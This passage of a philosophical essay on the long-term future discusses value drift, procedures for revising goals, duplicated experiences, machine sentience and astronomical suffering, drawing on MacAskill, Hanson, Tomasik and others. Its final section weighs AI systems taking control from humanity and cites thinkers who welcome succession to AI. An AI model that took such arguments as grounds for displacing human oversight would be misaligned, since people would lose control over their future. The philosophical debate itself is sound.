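If they are right, hardly any makers would choose the right goals at the first attempt. But this isn't a reason to let goals drift, because a lineage whose goals drifted would be unlikely to reach the right ones and wouldn't keep them if it did. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* accepts the case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that events this century could shape the far future, but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether their effects will be good.

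### Whether drift improves values

Changes such as the abolition of slavery give people reason to hope that values improve when they are free to change. Hanson is more suspicious. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that values about work, family, death and international relations have changed, and that each change typically ended a fight between factions. He says the winners then told stories about why everyone should be happy with the result, and he asks how far we can trust them.

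People judge the past by the values they hold now, so the past can look worse even if nothing has improved. Suppose a society settled ten moral questions by tossing coins at the start of every century. By its own standards, it would always be right about all ten, and its ancestors would have been right about five on average. It would therefore always seem to have made moral progress. But there is better evidence that abolition was an improvement, because people who had lived both as slaves and in freedom could compare the two, and their testimony didn't depend on which side had won the argument.

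Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a debate in which Hanson describes today's values as a mixture of earlier adaptations. In his account, farming favoured hierarchy and obedience, and growing wealth has since let people return to some of the habits of foragers. He predicts that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances, as our ancestors were to theirs. Anyone who wanted to fix today's values forever would therefore need a reason for choosing this moment in a long series of adjustments.

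The other speaker, Katja, didn't object to every change. She wouldn't mind if her taste in food changed, as long as she could still eat food she enjoyed. When Hanson asked what change worried her, she suggested AI systems that only want to make a profit. He answered that people already want profit. But people also want other things, and losing those other things is a good reason to worry.

Competition can remove what people value, so adaptation isn't the same as improvement. In a reply in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, someone who appears to be Hanson agrees that people value parts of their culture that would be lost if very different cultures replaced it. He therefore doesn't defend drift for its own sake or believe that present values are correct.

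Some protections also have to hold all the time. Forethought gives basic human rights as an example, and notes that a degree of stability may be necessary to stop bad values from being locked in later. In *Capturing the cosmos*, the physicist Olson imagines a philosophy that opposes all expansion into space and prevails for 1,000 years. If that philosophy falls out of favour long enough for someone to launch one self-replicating probe, the outcome for the universe is the same as if it had never existed. A protection with only a one in a thousand chance of lapsing in any century has about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting a million years without a lapse.

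### Goals that include a way to revise them

Someone who distrusts both fixed values and drift can try to preserve a way of changing values. Forethought thinks it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If G stands for a lineage's goals and e for the evidence and arguments it has met, the rule is

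new G = R(G, e)

where R is the procedure for revision. The goals may change beyond recognition while R stays the same, so the safeguards that would have protected G now have to protect R.

MacAskill wants society to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which it can guide itself towards very good outcomes without knowing in advance what they are. A society in that state would plausibly face a very low risk of permanent catastrophe, accommodate many moral outlooks, keep many possible futures open, and make major decisions thoughtfully. Viatopia describes what a revision procedure should achieve but doesn't specify the procedure.

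Whoever writes R gains much of the power that fixing G would have given them. Even under majority rule, the outcome depends on who can vote. If a million digital voters doubled in number every month, they would outnumber ten billion people within 14 months. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that denying digital beings rights could be a grave injustice, but that giving them a permanent majority could lose almost everything worthwhile, according to views that give human values special importance.

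The choice might also fall to whoever became most powerful first. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system and increase its energy supply to about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. That country or company could outgrow its rivals without fighting them, then write the procedure alone.

A procedure also needs a standard for preferring one set of goals to another. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard tells Hanson that people can use a higher value to choose between two others, but they aren't then questioning the higher one. He replies that her example, about owning many clothes, concerns a strategy and not a value. Many revisions in a lineage would probably also be changes of strategy, since a better understanding of the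 facts would change its methods. Callard's point still applies to deeper revisions, even if R can amend itself, because the first version of R would decide which amendments to accept.

Designers must also decide what can trigger a revision of the goals. If any new argument were enough, a sufficiently persuasive speaker could redirect the lineage, but requiring every member to agree would fix its goals in practice. Suppose a good proposal has a 90 per cent chance of passing a vote and a corrupt one has a 1 per cent chance. Requiring three votes, each a century apart, would reduce the corrupt proposal's chance to one in a million and the good one's to 73 per cent. This assumes the votes are independent, and a corrupt proposal could pass all three if the deception behind it lasted two centuries.

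It may be hard to tell a legitimate revision from corruption. As with redesigned successors, a long series of approved changes could lead to goals the founders would have rejected. If a restored judge instead compares every change with the founders' goals, the lineage can't progress beyond what the founders could be persuaded to accept.

How a change came about is also evidence. People who profit from digital workers might train their AI advisers to be biased, then conclude that digital workers have no moral claims. A new preference may also protect itself. *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives the example of someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and wants to keep that desire. A self-protecting change deserves extra scrutiny, but self-protection can't be a decisive test, because a permanent ban on slavery also protects itself.

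Forethought suggests that an institution could postpone the hardest choices by becoming stable gradually. It might first make itself secure for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and fix particular values only as its confidence in them grew. This would be much easier for an institution on one planet than for a fleet of probes, whose makers can't revise their choices after launch. By Olson's figures, no message could ever get back to the Milky Way from seven out of eight of the galaxies that very fast probes eventually reached. The probes could carry this gradual procedure with them, but probes that encountered different evidence and arguments might settle on very different goals.

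### What a repeated experience is worth

A lineage with good goals might still fill the future with repetition. If its aim is to create happiness, the most efficient plan may be to find the best experience its computers can produce and run it over and over.

Running an identical experience twice may not create more experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, or only one, which he calls Unification. He accepts Duplication, partly because Unification would imply that making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain adds no pain.

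The size of the universe makes this consequence worse. If the universe is infinite, chance processes have probably produced every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification is also true, nobody could cause any new pain or pleasure, because each experience would already exist. A person's brain might even start producing experience at 10:32 one evening, when it entered a state that had never occurred anywhere else, and stop two minutes later. In *Re: Bostrom Paper* (2008), a mailing-list critic calls the step from ethics to Duplication "wishful thinking". That is a fair criticism of the ethical argument, since an unwelcome conclusion can be true. Bostrom's other arguments, such as the oddity of a brain's experience depending on events in distant galaxies, don't have this weakness.

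He also argues that the quantity of an experience can be a fraction. Suppose a conscious program runs on unreliable components that, by luck, give all the right outputs. He thinks less reliable components produce less experience, although it feels exactly the same. A failing machine might therefore contain 0.85 of a mind. If he is right, a lineage of machines could lose some of its experience without any of its minds being able to notice.

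Whether copying a mind creates more experience is a separate question from how much that experience is worth. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds of equal size. In Variety, everybody has an excellent life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everybody is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles imply that Homogeneity is.

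If everybody in Variety were raised to the welfare level of the best-off person, some people would gain and nobody would lose, so by the first principle the new world would be better than Variety. It would have the same number of people as Homogeneity, at the same level of welfare, so by the second principle the two would be equally good. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety. Anyone who rejects this conclusion while keeping both principles has to accept that something besides people's levels of welfare affects how good a world is.

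The Saturation View makes similar experiences count for less as their number grows. In a simplified version, if w is the total welfare in experiences of one type and B is the most that the type can contribute, its value is

B × (1 − e^(−w/B))

Let B be 1,000 and let each experience contain one unit of welfare. Ten copies of an experience are then worth 9.95, almost as much as ten different ones. A million copies are worth only 1,000. A thousand very different types with a thousand copies of each are worth about 632,000, although the total welfare is the same. (The full theory also measures how similar the types are.)

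MacAskill offers several reasons to value variety for its own sake. Most people who could live extremely long lives would prefer many different wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the best one, even if they never got bored. Michelangelo's David seems to have a value that its thousandth replica lacks. He also thinks that valuing variety this way avoids several long-standing problems in population ethics. The intuition that variety matters for its own sake could be mistaken, because variety is often useful and also guards against being wrong about what is good. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill grants that the idea that variety matters isn't new.

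A finite mind eventually runs out of new thoughts, so on the Saturation View, each further trillion years of happy repetition adds less value than the one before, whereas if value is simply total welfare, each adds the same amount.

### Machines that feel nothing

A lineage of machines might keep its goals perfectly, be clever and know a great deal about itself, yet feel nothing. A writer for Oxford's Uehiro Centre points out that standard accounts of moral status start with healthy human adults, who are both self-conscious and able to feel. These accounts therefore give little guidance about a mind that has only one of these features.

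If only experience matters, a galaxy full of unfeeling machines is worth nothing in itself, however long it lasts. If satisfied preferences matter, it could be worth a great deal, provided that an unfeeling machine's preferences count. If knowledge and achievement have value of their own, some of it might also be worth preserving. Engineers couldn't tell whether the machines feel anything just by watching them behave, because a machine that feels nothing could produce the same reports as one that does. So the makers of a lineage meant to spread happiness would need better evidence that its members could be happy.

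### Suffering that repeats

The possibility that machines feel is also a reason for fear. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) estimates about a 70 per cent chance that human or posthuman colonisation of space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Colonists might spread wild animals to other planets or simulate them in vast numbers, and most wild animals die painfully soon after birth. AI systems might also run simple learning programs that suffer, either because nobody knew the programs could suffer or because they were profitable.

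If each of 100 billion probes ran such a program a thousand times a day, and each run caused one second of suffering, the probes would produce more than three million years of suffering every day. If the makers hadn't recognised the harm, error correction would preserve the harmful program.

A machine could cause suffering without having a cruel goal. Tomasik considers a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of an indifferent goal. To make them across a galaxy, it would need scientific research, which might include experiments on creatures that feel, and intelligent robots, which might suffer themselves. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem. Brilliant people eat meat while knowing how animals suffer for it, and a superintelligence could understand suffering just as well and still not care.

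He compares the suffering human expansion would cause with the suffering aliens might cause if they settled the same region instead. Suppose alien colonists would cause 1 unit of suffering and compassionate human colonists 0.5. If compassionate people have an even chance of losing control of Earth's expansion, and the result would then be as bad as alien settlement, Earth's colonists would cause 0.75 units on average. Expansion would reduce suffering only if aliens had more than a 75 per cent chance of settling the region if humanity did not. MacAskill estimates that chance at around 50 per cent if no civilisation from Earth settles it. With these numbers expansion would increase suffering, but a small change in the assumed harms could reverse the result.

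MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves four to ten times as much weight as happiness. But he expects future societies to miss opportunities for good more often than they create bad things. He therefore suspects improving good futures is the higher priority, though he says he is far from certain.

*The Reified Referent* warns that valuing variety could encourage people to create new kinds of bad experiences as well as good ones. The Saturation View also treats suffering the same way as happiness by default, so the millionth identical torture would add very little badness. That is uncomfortably close to the conclusion that led Bostrom to reject Unification. MacAskill admits that some of the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept, although he thinks any view that avoids fanatical conclusions will have similar implications. The theory could discount repeated happiness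 but not repeated pain, but it would then need some other way to avoid fanatical conclusions.

### Successors that live for a day

Resetting minds to keep them faithful to their first goals could harm them. Suppose an institution wakes 11 copies of its founding judge once a year, gives them a day to decide a case, and then erases everything they have learned. Over a million years, it would create 11 million separate one-day lives, unless each waking is better seen as another day in a single life.

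If the days are pleasant and only total welfare matters, these lives make the world better. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that death may be bad in itself, and that a digital being might die when its program stops or someone alters it enough. The institution would then cause 11 million deaths. On some theories of population ethics, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a positive threshold. If the threshold were 10 units and each day contained 3, each of these happy lives would make the world worse by 7.

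The designers might build judges that want to be reset, but the judges' consent would mean little because the designers would have chosen it for them. It would be better to let each judge go on living after its decision, with its memories but without authority over the institution. A new copy of the original could hear the next case, but the institution would have to support 11 million retired judges by the end of the million years.

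A reset also removes what a judge has learned about the founders' mistakes. If a hundred judges in succession came to doubt the same law, the institution would have no record of their doubts unless it kept their reasons. To revise its goals, a lineage could store those reasons even if it didn't keep the judges in office.

### Who should inherit

If humans died out, another species from Earth or aliens might still settle this part of the universe. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Together with his estimate for aliens, this suggests roughly a one in four chance or less that nobody would ever settle the region. Preventing human extinction would therefore mostly affect who lived there.

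The same applies if AI systems took control from humanity, because their civilisation would probably continue to grow. Anyone who thinks this outcome would be worse in the long run must believe that their civilisation would be worse than one under human control. MacAskill expects most readers to believe this, but he doesn't see why they should be confident if they think nobody can compare the long-term effects of different countries' dominance. He and Moorhouse also accept that a society run by AI systems could reach one of the best futures if the systems found the right moral view and acted on it.

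Some people would welcome artificial successors even if their values were unlike ours. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" and thought that people should help them and eventually give way to them. In 2023 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that people should prepare for a succession to AI instead of resisting it. Hanson thinks that people who fear future AI systems much more than future humans are mostly favoring their own group. He expects AI systems to be more like us than their critics suppose, partly because they will take on roles in human society. He also expects our biological descendants to become much less like us.

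This is a good reason not to judge successors by their resemblance to us, since people in the distant future may not resemble us either. But values unlike ours could be almost anything. Some machines might care about kinds of music or friendship that no human could understand, and their civilisation might be wonderful. Others might care only about how many copies they made and feel nothing, or be indifferent to the suffering of those they used. Someone could accept the first kind without accepting the rest. It would also matter whether successors could discover that they were wrong, as people sometimes have.

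Tomasik doubts that people who fear suffering can prevent expansion into space, and suggests a compromise in which they accept it in exchange for strong safeguards against suffering. Each side would probably get more of what it wants than it could by fighting, but the safeguards would have to last as long as the colonists did.

Olson thinks distant galaxies may go to whoever is prepared to launch first and stop others from competing. The benefits of filling those galaxies would arrive millions of years too late to interest investors, so he expects the motive to be something like religion. A group would need to be nearly certain of its purpose before launching, and it would have reason to expel doubters. The people most likely to launch self-replicating machines might therefore be the least likely to give them any way to revise their goals.
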